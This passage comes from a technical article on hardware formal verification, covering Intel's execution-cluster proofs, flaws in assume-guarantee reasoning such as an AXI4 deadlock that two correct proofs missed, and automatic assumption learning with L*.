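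Starting with most of the circuit unknown has a cost, because the unknown values include states that the real cluster can never reach. To exclude them, the engineers wrote a control invariant, a statement about the cluster's internal signals that should always be true. Write E for the assumptions about the cluster's surroundings, C for the internal conditions that a microinstruction needs, and I for the control invariant. Leaving aside the basic constraints that set up each operation, the argument runs as follows:

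- If E and C hold, the microinstruction's result matches its specification.
- If E and I hold, C holds.
- I holds after the chip has initialised, and stays true from each tick to the next.

The engineers proved all three, which leaves only E to discharge. The invariant was large, with about 800 parts, because the chip saves power by switching off the clock in idle circuits. If every clock had kept running, many of the internal conditions would have followed directly from the assumptions about the inputs. Kaivola and colleagues still considered finding such invariants "something of a black art", much as Qadeer had described the work on VGI ten years before.

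The engineers also had to prove that each unit received the right inputs, which may come from the register file or, through a bypass, from an earlier operation. Further proofs showed that the right microinstructions update the registers inside the cluster and that nothing else changes them.

### Checking the assumptions at the boundary

The proofs cover the addresses and data that the execution cluster sends to the memory cluster and the data that comes back, but they do not model memory itself. They assume that the neighbouring clusters follow the rules for these exchanges, and they also make assumptions about scheduling. A microinstruction can take several ticks longer to update one of the cluster's registers than to read it. The cluster works correctly only if no other microinstruction reads that register in between, which usually depends on scheduling rules outside the cluster.

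Engineers discovered many of these assumptions when a proof failed. They examined the failure and either reported a design bug or added the missing assumption. Adding an assumption is risky because a false one excludes runs that can happen on the real chip, and the proof then misses any bug in those runs.

To reduce this risk, Intel's tools automatically translated every external assumption into a checker, a small program that monitors a simulation and reports any violation. The checkers ran alongside the full-chip tests Intel was already running. They exposed assumptions that were wrong or too restrictive, and the engineers made many corrections. A checker could also reveal a fault outside the cluster. For example, microcode (the stored sequences of microinstructions for complex instructions) might fail to keep two operations far enough apart.

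Intel proved the first premise of the simple rule, that the cluster is correct under its assumptions, and tested the second, that the rest of the chip satisfies them. The simulations covered a few minutes of operation, so they could miss an assumption that fails only after a rare combination of events. Several other links between the levels rested on testing or human judgement.

| Link | How Intel checked it | Proved? |
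|---|---|---|
| Design text and circuit schematics | Formal equivalence checking, which compares two descriptions of the same logic | Yes |
| Execution cluster and its formal specification | Symbolic simulation and invariants | Yes, under the boundary assumptions |
| Boundary assumptions and the neighbouring clusters | Checkers in full-chip simulation | No |
| Formal specification and intended behaviour | Engineers' reading of written specifications | No |
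| All clusters together and the instruction set | Full-chip simulation | No |
| Design text and the physical chip | Tests on manufactured chips | No |

### What the proofs missed

Between five and eight people worked on the project at any time, for a total of about twenty person-years. A conventional testing team for the cluster would have been about the same size or slightly smaller. Every night the team re-ran a selection of the proofs on the latest design, which caught most of the design errors, and a complete weekly run caught the rest. The proofs used a fraction of the computing power that a normal set of simulations needs.

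Five bugs got past the proofs. Full-chip testing caught two before manufacture. The other three reached silicon, and Intel had to fix them before the chip was ready for sale.

Two of the five bugs escaped because the relevant proofs were not finished in time. Full-chip testing caught one, in which reading certain stored constants corrupted the outcome of a later floating-point comparison. The other reached silicon. It occurred when both threads broadcast a mode setting at the same moment and the cluster stored one thread's value for both. Most of the proofs about the cluster's registers came after Intel had sent the first version of the design to the factory.

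The other three came from wrong specifications. In the first, a rounding-related flag behaved incorrectly because the design and its specification had both inherited material from an older processor, and both lacked the same intended change. Full-chip testing caught that bug, but the other two reached silicon. In one, the cluster wrongly signalled an event when it stored a particular value, and the specification had left that signal undefined. In the other, the execution cluster reported the wrong type of error for certain memory accesses. It had correctly followed its protocol with the memory cluster, but the protocol produced the wrong result for the program, so a proof that each cluster follows the protocol can't find the fault.

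Kaivola and colleagues conclude that no bug escaped through a failure of their method. That is fair to the proof technique, but writing the specification is part of any such project, and mistakes there accounted for most of the missed bugs. The team thought that mechanically comparing their specification with the one used in simulation would probably have exposed at least two of the three errors.

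Fewer bugs reached silicon from the execution cluster than from any other cluster. This is good evidence that proof can replace most testing at this level. It is weaker evidence that proof is better than testing, because Kaivola and colleagues do not give the other clusters' counts, and the clusters differ in difficulty. On the Pentium 4, for example, the memory cluster was the largest source of hardware bugs. Execution units also suit symbolic simulation unusually well, and the team could reuse code and experience from several earlier projects.

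### Why the whole chip is still simulated and emulated

Proving a property of a full chip leads to state explosion again, and it also requires an accurate description of everything the chip will work with. *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) lists software, attached devices and the surrounding environment among the things that are hard to model. It describes formal verification as indispensable for well-defined properties of local subsystems, but rarely enough to validate a full system.

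Simulation is too slow to run much real software, so chip makers also use emulators, special hardware that engineers configure to behave like the new design. Emulators are often fast enough to run the design's software before the chip exists. Synopsys (2026), which sells emulators, reported in *Synopsys Enables AMD Instinct MI455X GPU Design with Comprehensive Multi-Die Solution* that AMD used them on its latest AI processor. AMD emulated individual blocks and subsystems first, then the whole chip, with models of up to 20 billion gates. It also used formal tools and simulation, but Synopsys does not say how much of the design AMD proved correct.

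Some faults appear only when the parts run together. Two teams may interpret a signal differently, and each team's tests will then repeat its own mistake. Intel attributed 11.4% of the Pentium 4's bugs to miscommunication, which included wrong assumptions about what another unit was doing. Power saving creates further dependencies, since a unit may return data late if part of it was switched off. Blocks can also wait for one another forever, as in the AXI4 deadlock in the next case.

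Such combinations are harder to test thoroughly than the behaviour of a single unit. Before the Pentium 4 went to manufacture, Intel's tests had reached almost 90% of the situations engineers were tracking within units, but only 75% of those between units.

System-level problems remain common. In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, only 5% of respondents working on chips designed for manufacture reported that their first silicon was good enough for production, down from 14.4% in 2024. Verification Academy's summary of the survey, *2026 Functional Verification Study*, gives the number of such respondents as 320. The reported causes of new chip versions included firmware, security, power and timing as well as ordinary logic errors. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* argues that the hardest failures increasingly arise where "separately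 verified assumptions meet". The survey is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it, and Siemens warns against attributing the decline to any single factor.

### How far proof now extends

By 2021 the approach used on the Core i7 had become routine at Intel. Bar Kama and Kaivola report that engineers had formally verified the arithmetic and other data-processing circuits in the execution cluster of every Intel Core processor since 2005. By then a typical cluster had more than 5,000 microinstructions.

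They also found a gap in what those proofs covered. Specifications often leave part of a result undefined, for instance when no program will ever use it. A circuit can put anything there and still pass, including data left behind by an earlier operation. Bar Kama and Kaivola added a check that each result depends only on the operation's own inputs, and found several unnoticed leaks. The check covers the values that the cluster returns, but not timing, which the later Spectre attacks exploit.

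AMD applies model checking to selected high-risk parts of its Zen6 processor. In Pethani's *Formal Methods at the Silicon Frontier*, the engineer who leads that work describes using formal tools after manufacture as well. When a test on a real chip fails, engineers can see little of the chip's internal state, and reproducing the bug usually takes weeks or months. On Zen6, formal tools reduced this from weeks to days. They also helped engineers find workarounds and prove that the design behaved correctly with those workarounds in place.

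A proof can cover the whole core of a small processor. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) verifies a version of the open-source Ibex core with added hardware for memory protection. For the original Ibex, lowRISC's *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* describes a proof that the core and the official instruction-set specification always produce the same sequence of memory operations when given equivalent inputs. The proof has about 900 properties, and each step may assume the properties from all earlier steps. A good computer checks them in under 45 minutes, so lowRISC re-runs the proof automatically as the design changes. The proof applies to one specific configuration and has some exceptions, notably in how the core fetches instructions and in behaviour that the specification leaves open.

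Lee and Kang's proof goes beyond a single core, but their design lacks some features of commercial processors, including register renaming and the ability to execute several instructions in one step. They wrote the core in a small language from which software generates two versions, one for the proof and one for making hardware, and the link between these versions still relies on testing. Lee and Kang ran the official tests for the supported instructions on the hardware version, and used two-core test programs to confirm that it reordered memory operations as intended.

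## A deadlock that two correct proofs missed

Intel could only test whether the rest of the chip satisfied the assumptions behind its cluster proofs. Engineers can prove such assumptions by running a model checker on the blocks on both sides of an interface, but they then have to combine the two sets of results correctly. *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice* (2015), by Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues at Oski Technology, NVIDIA and Ikanos, describes several ways this goes wrong with commercial tools, based on their experience with real designs.

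Their method uses a monitor, a small piece of code that watches the signals between two blocks. The monitor contains the properties of the interface, and each property's name shows which block has to guarantee it. To check block A, the tool removes block B, assumes B's properties and tries to prove A's. To check B, it does the reverse. If every check passes, the engineers conclude that all the properties hold when the blocks run together.

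This looks like the invalid circular rule, in which each block assumes the other's claim with no mention of time. It usually works for safety properties because the tool searches for a counterexample, which for a safety property is a finite run that stops at the failure. The assumptions therefore have to hold only up to that tick, and the induction over time is still valid.

McMillan's general rule also covers liveness, but Agarwal and colleagues found it awkward in practice because engineers have to put many properties in order and maintain that order. The checks are also hard to write in the property language of SystemVerilog, a widely used hardware description language, because the obvious wording makes the tool test a claim again at every tick instead of once from the start.

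### Two queues that block each other

AXI4 is a standard from the chip designer Arm for connecting blocks on a chip. One block, the master, sends requests to read or write data, and the other, the slave, responds. They communicate over five channels, each with its own wires, but only two matter here. On the write-response channel, the slave signals whether a write succeeded and holds that response on the channel until the master signals that it has accepted it. The read-data channel works the same way, except that a read may return its data in several pieces, called beats, and the slave marks the last one.

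The standard lets the two channels operate independently, but in this design the master and the slave each kept write responses and read data in a single two-place queue, which can save circuitry. The master also handled responses strictly in order and removed a read from its queue only after receiving all of that read's beats.

Suppose the master is waiting for a two-beat read and the responses to two writes. The slave sends the first beat of the read and then the response to write 1, which together fill the master's queue. Next the slave offers the response to write 2, but the master won't accept it until it has finished the read. The last beat of the read is in the slave's queue behind the response to write 2, so the slave can't send that beat until the master accepts the response. Both blocks wait forever.

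Either block could prevent the deadlock by handling the two kinds of response separately, so Agarwal and colleagues consider it arguable which one has the bug. Chatterjee, Parsons and Dhodhi report in *Mechanism to Generate FIFO VC Dependency Graph* that deadlocks between the parts of a chip often escape even emulation. Parikh and Narayana write in *Deadlock Free Design Assurance Using Architectural Formal Verification* that if engineers find a deadlock in a manufactured chip and have no workaround, a new version could cost millions of dollars.

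### Why both proofs succeed

Two liveness properties should rule out the deadlock:

- **The master's guarantee:** whenever the slave offers a write response, the master eventually accepts it.
- **The slave's guarantee:** whenever the master accepts a beat that is not the last of its read, the slave eventually sends the last one.

When Agarwal and colleagues ran a model checker on a simplified version of the joined design, both properties failed, and the tool returned an infinite run that showed the deadlock. The real blocks were too large to model-check together, and different people had designed them, so the engineers needed to verify them separately.

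When the tool checks the master, it assumes the slave's guarantee, so the last beat always arrives. The master then finishes the read and accepts the response to write 2, and the check passes. When the tool checks the slave, it assumes the master's guarantee, so the master always accepts the response to write 2. The slave can then send the last beat, and this check passes too.

Each proof is correct about its own block, but the two together don't show that both guarantees hold in the joined design. Each block's guarantee is the other's assumption. Both guarantees fail in the deadlock, so that run violates the assumption in each check, and both checks exclude it. The same problem occurs with the two registers that each eventually equal 1 if the other does.

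### What a sound rule does with the same blocks

McMillan's rule avoids the false conclusion by restricting when each check may assume the other guarantee. To apply it, an engineer has to treat a liveness property as true or false at each tick, depending on what happens afterwards. If the last beat never comes, the slave's guarantee is false at the tick when the master accepts the first beat. The master's guarantee is false at any tick when the slave is offering a write response that the master will never accept.

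In the deadlock, the slave's guarantee becomes false first, because the master accepts the first beat before the slave offers the response to write 2. McMillan's rule lets the check on the slave assume the master's guarantee only up to and including the tick at which the slave's guarantee becomes false. That isn't enough to exclude the deadlock, so the check correctly fails. The method with the monitor hides the fault by letting the slave also rely on what the master will do with responses that the master has not yet received.

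Agarwal and colleagues confirmed this by trying to prove the slave's guarantee with the most generous assumptions the rule permits. The check failed on both the slave and the master. They could prove the master's guarantee on the master while assuming the slave's guarantee only at earlier ticks. So half of the circular argument was sound, but no choice of order could prove the other half. In McMillan's proof of Tomasulo's algorithm, by contrast, an instruction waits only for instructions that entered earlier.

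*Assume-Guarantee Based Compositional Reasoning for Synchronous Timing Diagrams*, by Amla, Emerson and colleagues, instead keeps the simple circular checks and adds a test of whether the circular reasoning is sound. The ordinary checks imply that if one guarantee holds on a run of the joined design, the other does too, so the only runs left to rule out are those on which both fail. For two pure liveness guarantees, the extra test checks just one of the blocks for such a run. It would catch the AXI4 fault, because the master on its own has a run in which the last beat never comes and the master never accepts the response to write 2.

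Amla and colleagues proved that this test always passes for many timing diagrams, which hardware designers use to show how signals should change. Each wait in such a diagram ends when one particular signal changes, and only the block that drives that signal is responsible for ending the wait, so two blocks can't each depend on the other to end it. The researchers applied the method to part of a bus interface from Lucent. For one property, checking the blocks together ran out of memory, but both separate checks finished.

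### Replacing "eventually" with a number

Agarwal and colleagues also rewrote the two guarantees as safety properties with time limits. The master has to accept a write response within a fixed number of ticks, and the slave has to send the last beat within another. They then repeated the separate checks, each assuming the other block's guarantee. With the master's limit set to 8 ticks, the results were:

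| Slave's limit | Check on the master | Check on the slave |
|---|---|---|
| 9 ticks or fewer | Passes | Fails |
| 10 or 11 ticks | Fails | Fails |
| 12 ticks or more | Fails | Passes |

The two checks cannot both pass, whatever limit is set on the slave. The master can accept the response to write 2 only after the last beat of the read arrives, so it meets its own limit only if the slave's limit is short. The slave can send that beat only after the master accepts the response, so the slave's limit must be long enough to include the master's delay. The slave's limit can be slightly longer than the master's without making the master's check fail, because the slave's count starts earlier, at the first beat of the read.

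An engineer who starts with 8 ticks for both blocks sees the slave fail, apparently because of the master. The obvious response is to give the slave more time, but at 12 ticks the slave passes and the master fails. Agarwal and colleagues found the same pattern with other limits for the master. An engineer can therefore find out that something is wrong without knowing anything about circular reasoning.

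YosysHQ's *Interpreting results FAQS*, part of the documentation for a verification tool, recommends time limits over liveness properties for another reason. It describes a deadlocked design that starts working again when a 64-bit counter overflows. The design satisfies a property that only requires it to work "eventually", but at a billion ticks a second the overflow would take about 585 years.

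A time limit that is too short makes the tool report acceptable behaviour as an error. In *Achieving Full Liveness Proofs via a Systematic Assume-Guarantee Approach*, Simic and Baddam (2025) show that engineers can use safety properties and still prove a liveness property in full. For a controller in a Qualcomm processor, they replaced the liveness property with a chain of safety properties that implied it.

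### An underflow that the tool discards

Safety properties can also produce false proofs, as another of the 2015 examples shows. Block A sends packets to block B, which stores up to eight of them in a queue. A signal called "push" is 1 when A sends a packet, and B sets "pop" to 1 when it removes one. The monitor counts the packets in the queue by adding push and subtracting pop at every tick. A guarantees that the count plus push is never more than 8, so the queue can't overflow. B guarantees that pop is never more than the count, so B never reports removing a packet from an empty queue.

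The counter has four bits, so it can hold the numbers 0 to 15, and subtracting 1 from 0 gives 15. Suppose a bug in B sometimes sets pop to 1 when the queue is empty and A is sending nothing, which breaks B's guarantee. At the next tick the counter reads 15, which breaks A's guarantee whether or not A sends a packet, even though A has behaved correctly.

When the tool checks B, it assumes A's guarantee. Every run that shows the bug stops at the underflow, because no input at the next tick can satisfy the assumption. Engineers call this a dead end. Some tools discard any run that reaches a dead end, so they miss the bug and report B's guarantee as proved.

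Discarding dead ends can seem reasonable. Suppose an engineer wants to assume that an input never keeps the same value for three ticks in a row. A common way to write this is a small state machine that enters an error state one tick after the input breaks the rule, together with an assumption that the machine is never in that state. If the design fails at the tick of the illegal input, the run has not yet violated the assumption, so the tool reports a failure that the engineer regards as false. Discarding the run prevents that report. The SystemVerilog standard does not specify what tools should do with dead ends, and Agarwal and colleagues found that some tools kept them all while others discarded those of certain lengths.

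Discarding dead ends reopens the loophole that Abadi and Lamport closed with their stricter contract. B breaks its guarantee first, but the tool doesn't count this as a violation because A's guarantee fails a tick later. This can happen without B predicting what A will do, because the assumption about A depends on a counter that B itself changes.

The fix is to rewrite A's guarantee as "when the count is 8, A does not send". This is equivalent to the original for counts from 0 to 8. But after an underflow, when the count is 15, the new assumption still allows the run to continue, so the tool reports B's failure.

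### Loops within a tick

The method with the monitor lets each check assume the other block's properties at the same tick as the property it is proving. That is safe only if the blocks do not depend on each other within that tick. Suppose block A drives a signal *f*, and block B immediately copies it to a signal *g*, with no latch in between. The engineer writes three properties:

- A guarantees that *f* is 1.
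- B guarantees that *g* is 1.
- B guarantees that if *f* is 0, *g* is 0.

B's guarantees are easy to prove if *f* is 1, because *g* is a copy of *f*. In the check on A, the tool assumes that *g* is 1 and that *g* would be 0 if *f* were 0. Together these imply that *f* is 1, so A passes whatever its circuit does. If A sets *f* to 0 at the fifth tick, *g* also becomes 0, and both blocks violate their guarantees at the same time.

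Tools warn when wires and gates form a loop without a latch. This circuit need not contain such a loop, because the dependency is only partly in the circuit: it runs from *f* to *g* through B's circuit and back to *f* through the properties. Agarwal and colleagues report that tools did not warn about loops of this kind. McMillan's rule excludes them because it requires an order for any claims that support each other within a tick.

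### An expression that changed its meaning

Engineers can also write a liveness check that catches nothing, even when their reasoning is correct. They used to write "if *a* is true, *b* is eventually true" in SystemVerilog as `a |-> ##[0:$] b`, which means that *b* follows *a* after zero or more ticks. Under the 2009 edition of the standard, that expression is always true, even if *a* and *b* are inputs that can take any value. A deadlock check written this way therefore passes on any design, and Agarwal and colleagues found that tools did not usually warn about it.

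The cause is the distinction between strong and weak sequences. A strong sequence has to finish, but a weak one fails only if some finite run makes finishing impossible. No finite run can rule out finishing here, because *b* might still become true later. The standard treats a sequence in an assertion or an assumption as weak unless the engineer marks it as strong, as kroening (2025) notes in *SVA*, a change to a program that reads such properties. Agarwal and colleagues advise writing `s_eventually` instead, which keeps the intended meaning.

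### Checking the assumptions

Most of these faults involve assumptions that exclude too much, and the simplest safeguard is to check that the assumptions allow any runs at all. *The Role of Coverage in Formal Verification, Part 2* (TeamVerify, 2011) gives an example from a Cadence tool. An engineer wants to assume that once a signal *a* rises, it stays high for a few ticks and then falls as *b* rises. The first version of the assumption requires this pattern to start at every tick, so *a* would have to be high and low at once. No run can satisfy it, and the tool reports the conflict immediately.

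The second version starts the pattern only at ticks when *a* is high. Some runs are now possible, so the tool no longer reports a conflict. But *a* is high for several ticks in a row, and each tick starts a new copy of the pattern that conflicts with the previous copy. The tool found this problem only when a simulation reached a dead end. The correct version starts the pattern only when *a* changes from low to high.

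YosysHQ's tool can check that at least one run of each length satisfies all the assumptions. Its documentation warns that a design able to stall forever will pass this check, even if the assumptions rule out everything else it should do.

Bao (2017), in *Coverage of Compositional Property Sets for Hardware and Hardware-dependent Software*, proposes two stronger checks. The first tests whether an assumption is implementable, meaning that some real circuit could satisfy it whatever the block does. Formally, for every sequence of the block's outputs up to now and of its earlier inputs, some value of the current input must satisfy the assumption. A solver can check this without a design for the neighbouring block.

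This condition rules out two of the faults in the 2015 examples. After B's underflow, no value of push satisfies the original assumption about the queue, so that assumption is not implementable. The assumptions about *g* are not implementable either, because when *f* is 0, one requires *g* to be 1 and the other requires it to be 0.

Bao's other check looks for loops within a tick. It lists which inputs and outputs an assumption links at the same tick, adds the links inside the block's circuit, and searches for a cycle. The check sometimes reports a loop that can never occur, because it looks only at how the assumptions are written and not at what the circuit does. Bao proves that circular reasoning is sound for safety properties if the assumptions pass both checks. The proof does not cover liveness, so these checks would not have caught the AXI4 deadlock.

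Bao tested the checks on the specification of a block that connects a processor to an Infineon bus. The specification had 72 basic assumptions about 36 signals, and the design and verification teams had already reviewed them thoroughly. The tool divided them into nine groups and analysed each within 190 milliseconds. It found two faults, both in a group of about 30 lines.

One fault came from two assumptions that were each reasonable alone. The first required the bus's ready signal to be 1 at the tick after the bus was idle. The second required that signal to equal the block's ready output whenever the block was driving the bus. If the block started driving the bus right after an idle tick and set its ready output to 0, no value of the signal could satisfy both. The model checker would have ignored every such run, although one goal of the verification was to prove that the block never behaves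 that way. The other fault was a loop in which an assumption made a signal that grants access to the bus depend on one of the block's outputs, which depended on the same signal within the same tick.

Engineers also make mistakes keeping track of separate proofs. They have usually combined the results with their own scripts, and *Next-Generation Formal Property Verification* (Seligman, Baddam and colleagues, 2024) lists common errors. A script may never run the proof of a newly added property, or may leave out a new instruction when it splits a proof into cases. A tool may also have proved an assumption only for the first 50 ticks after reset, while the proof that depends on it is reported as complete.

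Their remedy is Proof Structure, a feature of Cadence's model checker. The engineer describes how the proofs depend on one another, and the tool works out what they establish together. In the last example, it would report that the main property holds for 50 ticks. When properties depend on each other in a circle, the tool automatically sets up the induction over time, so the engineer can't accidentally leave out the delay.

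Qualcomm used the feature on a design that translates memory addresses, with more than 50 proofs. A full run had taken several days with a script, partly because the engineer ran the proofs in sequence to avoid relying on an unproved assumption. With Proof Structure, many proofs could run in parallel, and the full run took less than a day. Seligman and colleagues, who work at Cadence and Qualcomm, report that the proofs found seven bugs, including one that simulation and emulation had missed for two years.

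## Finding contracts automatically, and whether decomposition saves work

In the chip cases so far, people wrote the contracts, and this took far more effort than running the checks. Since the early 2000s, researchers have been building programs that compute the assumptions automatically. These programs also made it practical to test, on many systems, whether splitting a verification problem saves work.

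### The weakest assumption

The simple rule requires an assumption A such that M1 satisfies the property P under A, and M2 satisfies A. A must be strict enough to prevent M1 from violating P, but if it is too strict, M2 violates A even though the combined system is correct.

The weakest assumption is the least restrictive condition on M1's surroundings that ensures P. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, define it as the assumption that any neighbour M2 satisfies exactly when M1 and M2 together satisfy P. If M2 breaks the weakest assumption, the system therefore has a real fault, whereas if M2 breaks a hand-written assumption, that assumption may just be too strict.

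A weakest assumption exists for any finite-state component and any safety property, and a program can compute it from M1 and P alone. But it can be very large, because it has to describe every acceptable neighbour, including ones nobody will build. A much smaller assumption is often enough for a proof about one particular M2. A later case is the weakest assumption computed for an aircraft's taxiing controller, whose surroundings include a neural network.

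### Learning an assumption from queries

Cobleigh, Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu (2003), in *Learning Assumptions for Compositional Verification*, start from a small guess at the assumption and improve it until the proof succeeds or a fault appears. They use L*, Dana Angluin's algorithm for learning an unknown set of action sequences. It produces an automaton, a state machine that accepts exactly the sequences in the set.

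L* relies on answers to two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether one sequence belongs to the set. A conjecture is a complete automaton, and if it is wrong, the answer must include a sequence that it misclassifies.

The algorithm keeps a table of sequences and their possible continuations. It treats two sequences as leading to the same state if they get the same answers for every continuation tried so far. After a wrong conjecture, it adds a continuation that separates two sequences it had wrongly merged, so each conjecture has more states than the one before. If the correct automaton has *n* states, L* makes at most *n* − 1 wrong conjectures.

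Here the unknown set is the weakest assumption, and a model checker supplies the answers. For a membership query, it runs M1 in surroundings that perform only the given sequence, and the answer is "no" if M1 can violate P. For a conjecture, it checks the two premises of the simple rule:

- If M1 can violate P under the conjecture, the conjecture is too weak, and L* receives the counterexample.
- If M1 passes and M2 satisfies the conjecture, P is proved.
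- If M1 passes but M2 has a run that breaks the conjecture, the model checker replays that run against M1. If M1 then violates P, the joined system has a real fault. Otherwise the conjecture is too strong, and L* receives the run.

The process always ends, because L* would eventually reach the weakest assumption, which gives a definite answer. It often ends sooner.

### A worked example

Cobleigh and colleagues illustrate the method with a channel made of two components, Input and Output. Input accepts a value (*input*), passes it on (*send*) and waits for an acknowledgement (*ack*). Output waits for *send*, delivers the value (*output*) and then performs *ack*. Neither component can perform *send* or *ack* without the other. The property requires inputs and outputs to alternate, starting with an input. Input is M1 and Output is M2. The assumption can mention *send*, *output* and *ack*, but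 not *input*, because Output takes no part in that action.

In round 1, L* starts with single actions. The sequence *output* is unacceptable, because the output could come before any input. The sequences *send* and *ack* are acceptable, the second because Input can't take part in an acknowledgement before it has sent anything, so that run never happens. The first conjecture therefore permits sends and acknowledgements in any order but no outputs. The check on Input fails with the run *input*, *send*, *ack*, *input*, in which a second input arrives before any output. L* receives only *send*, *ack* from this run, because the assumption doesn't cover *input*.

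In **round 2**, L* tries *ack* as a continuation. Because *ack* is acceptable at the start but not after *send*, the new conjecture has two states. The starting state permits *ack* and *send*, and *send* leads to the second state. The second state permits *output* or another *send*, and both lead back to the start. Input satisfies the property under this conjecture. Output only repeats the sequence *send*, *output*, *ack*, which the conjecture permits, so the proof is complete.

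The replay step would matter if, for example, Output acknowledged each value before delivering it. Output would then have the run *send*, *ack*, which the second conjecture forbids. Replaying this run against Input produces two inputs in a row, so the fault is real.

Cobleigh and colleagues also try a version of Output that can accept several sends before delivering anything. This version can perform *send*, *send*, *output*, which the second conjecture forbids because the second *send* returns the conjecture to its start state. But Input never sends twice without an acknowledgement in between, so the replay finds no violation, and L* has to weaken the conjecture.

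**Round 3.** The new conjecture has a third state that permits everything. The automaton enters this state on an action from the surroundings that Input would block, since nothing after that can happen in the real system. This conjecture is too weak because it treats the point after an output the same as the start. It therefore permits *send*, *output*, *ack*, *output*, with no new input before the second output.

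**Round 4** adds a fourth state for the moment between an output and its acknowledgement, which removes the error. The result is the weakest assumption, and both checks pass. The original version of Output needed only two states.

### Does splitting the problem save work?

Cobleigh and colleagues tried the method on part of the control software for K9, an experimental Mars rover at NASA. One component carries out plans and another monitors conditions. The property requires that once the first component has read a variable they share, the second must not read it until the first has cleared it. The method detected a violation after four conjectures, the last of which had five states. Its largest search covered 464 states, compared with 3,630 for the whole system. But the method took 8.6 seconds, while checking the whole system took 0.5 seconds. The researchers considered the extra time reasonable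 because model checkers often fail by running out of memory.

Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke (2008) ran a much broader test in *Breaking up is hard to do*. For a set of systems and properties, they used two verification tools, FLAVERS and LTSA, to try every way of dividing each system's parts into two groups. They then enlarged the systems by adding copies of repeated parts and compared checking each split with checking the whole system.

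One system was a model of a self-service petrol station with customers, two pumps and an operator. Another, Chiron, was a model of a graphical user interface. The work of trying every split grows quickly with the number of parts. A station with three customers has six parts, and there are 31 ways to divide them into two groups. Each additional customer roughly doubles that number.

Even with the best split, the tools verified larger systems than they could verify whole in only a few cases, and those systems were only a few sizes larger. An engineer choosing a split in advance would probably do worse, because the researchers had tried every split.

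Păsăreanu and colleagues, who include Cobleigh, describe the same experiments more favourably. They report that for most properties of the petrol station and Chiron, learning performed better than checking the whole system and produced assumptions with a single state. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a method can save time or memory on systems the tools could already handle without letting them handle much larger ones. But handling larger systems is the reason for splitting a design.

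They also developed an improved method that keeps assumptions smaller by starting with only the shared actions that appear in the property and adding others when a counterexample turns out to be false. They tested it on a model of flight software for the Mars Exploration Rovers, in which several users compete for resources. With three users, the improved method finished in 12 seconds with an assumption of 8 states, while the original method had reached 377 states when its 30 minutes ran out.

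They then divided each system into all its parts and compared this method with checking the whole system, deliberately choosing some of the harder properties. Checking the whole was faster in 15 of the 16 tests, and in three of those the learning method did not finish within 30 minutes. The exception was the rover software with six users, where the whole-system check ran out of memory and the learning method finished in 92 seconds using 47 megabytes. With five users, checking the whole was still slightly faster. The learning method's advantage therefore appeared only at the largest size, which is consistent with the 2008 study.

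These results apply to assumptions that a program has to discover from scratch. They don't contradict the success of the Tomasulo proofs, which relied on people who knew why the processor worked and could state it in a few lemmas.

### Choosing where to cut

The 2008 study may have done poorly because it divided systems along the boundaries their designers drew. Those boundaries organise the design and may be bad places to divide a proof. Nam and Alur ignore them in *Learning-based Symbolic Assume-guarantee Reasoning with Automatic Decomposition*. Their program links each variable to all the variables whose next values depend on it, then divides the variables into groups of similar size with as few links as possible between groups. L* learns an assumption for each group.

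On 14 examples, they compared their program with NuSMV, a widely used model checker, working on the whole design. Splitting was much better on ten and much worse on the other four. Five of the examples show how large the differences were:

| Example | True/false variables | Time when split | Time for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| guidance2 | 122 | 6.6 s | Unfinished after 2 hours |
| msi3 | 70 | 32 s | Unfinished after 2 hours |
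| robot2 | 92 | 9.5 s | 1,039 s |
| syncarb4 | 21 | 332 s | 0.1 s |
| barrel2 | 60 | Unfinished after 2 hours | 4,886 s |

The size of the assumptions explains most of this. Each assumption had two states in guidance2, msi3 and robot2, but 131 in syncarb4. An engineer could not have predicted these sizes from the number of variables. The number of groups also mattered, but not in a consistent direction. Using four groups instead of two cut the running time of one example from 25 minutes to under a second, but made another fail to finish.

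The ten successes probably overstate how often splitting helps. One family of examples was artificial, and Nam and Alur knew in advance that it had small assumptions. They also enlarged some of the other examples because the tools finished the originals too quickly.

In *Data Mining Based Decomposition for Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Zhu, He and colleagues refined the choice of groups. They used a technique originally meant for finding patterns in large datasets to identify variables that tend to appear together in the design's update rules. Their program tries to keep such variables in the same group. The program was faster than checking the whole design on seven of eight examples, and slightly slower on the eighth.

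One of those examples, peterson, shows how much the choice of split matters. Checking it whole took 28 seconds, checking it with Nam and Alur's variable grouping took 114 seconds, and checking it with the new grouping took 0.65 seconds. The groups shared seven variables in both splits, so a narrow interface doesn't guarantee a small assumption, although it usually helps. The assumption's size also depends on what has to cross the interface in a particular order.

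### Dividing an invariant

L* produces automata, which suit small systems with a fixed number of parts. Many protocols have to work for any number of computers, so engineers usually prove them safe with an inductive invariant, a statement that is true at the start, remains true after every possible step and implies the safety property. Finding one for a large protocol is difficult because every step of every part must preserve it.

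In *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Dardik and Kang (2025) instead look for a separate invariant for each component. They first give each component a contract. An existing search tool can then look for a local invariant that shows the component satisfies its contract. Only that component's own steps have to preserve this invariant. They prove that the local invariants together form an inductive invariant for the whole system.

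The running example is a simplified version of two-phase commit, a protocol for updating several databases together. Each database has a resource manager, which sends a "prepared" message when it is ready to commit. A central transaction manager tells the resource managers to commit if all of them are prepared, and to abort otherwise. A resource manager that has not yet sent "prepared" can also abort on its own. The safety property is that no resource manager commits if another aborts.

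The resource managers can't ensure this alone, because the transaction manager might tell some to commit and others to abort. Two assumptions are enough: the transaction manager never sends both kinds of instruction, and it sends "commit" only after every resource manager has sent "prepared". The resource managers then have a local invariant with three parts:

- A resource manager that is still working has not sent "prepared".
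- One that has aborted either never sent "prepared" or was told to abort.
- One that has committed was told to commit.

If one resource manager has committed, the transaction manager has sent "commit". By the assumptions, every resource manager had already sent "prepared" and none was told to abort, so by the second part none has aborted. This argument doesn't use the transaction manager's memory. A separate check shows that the transaction manager satisfies the two assumptions, whatever the resource managers do.

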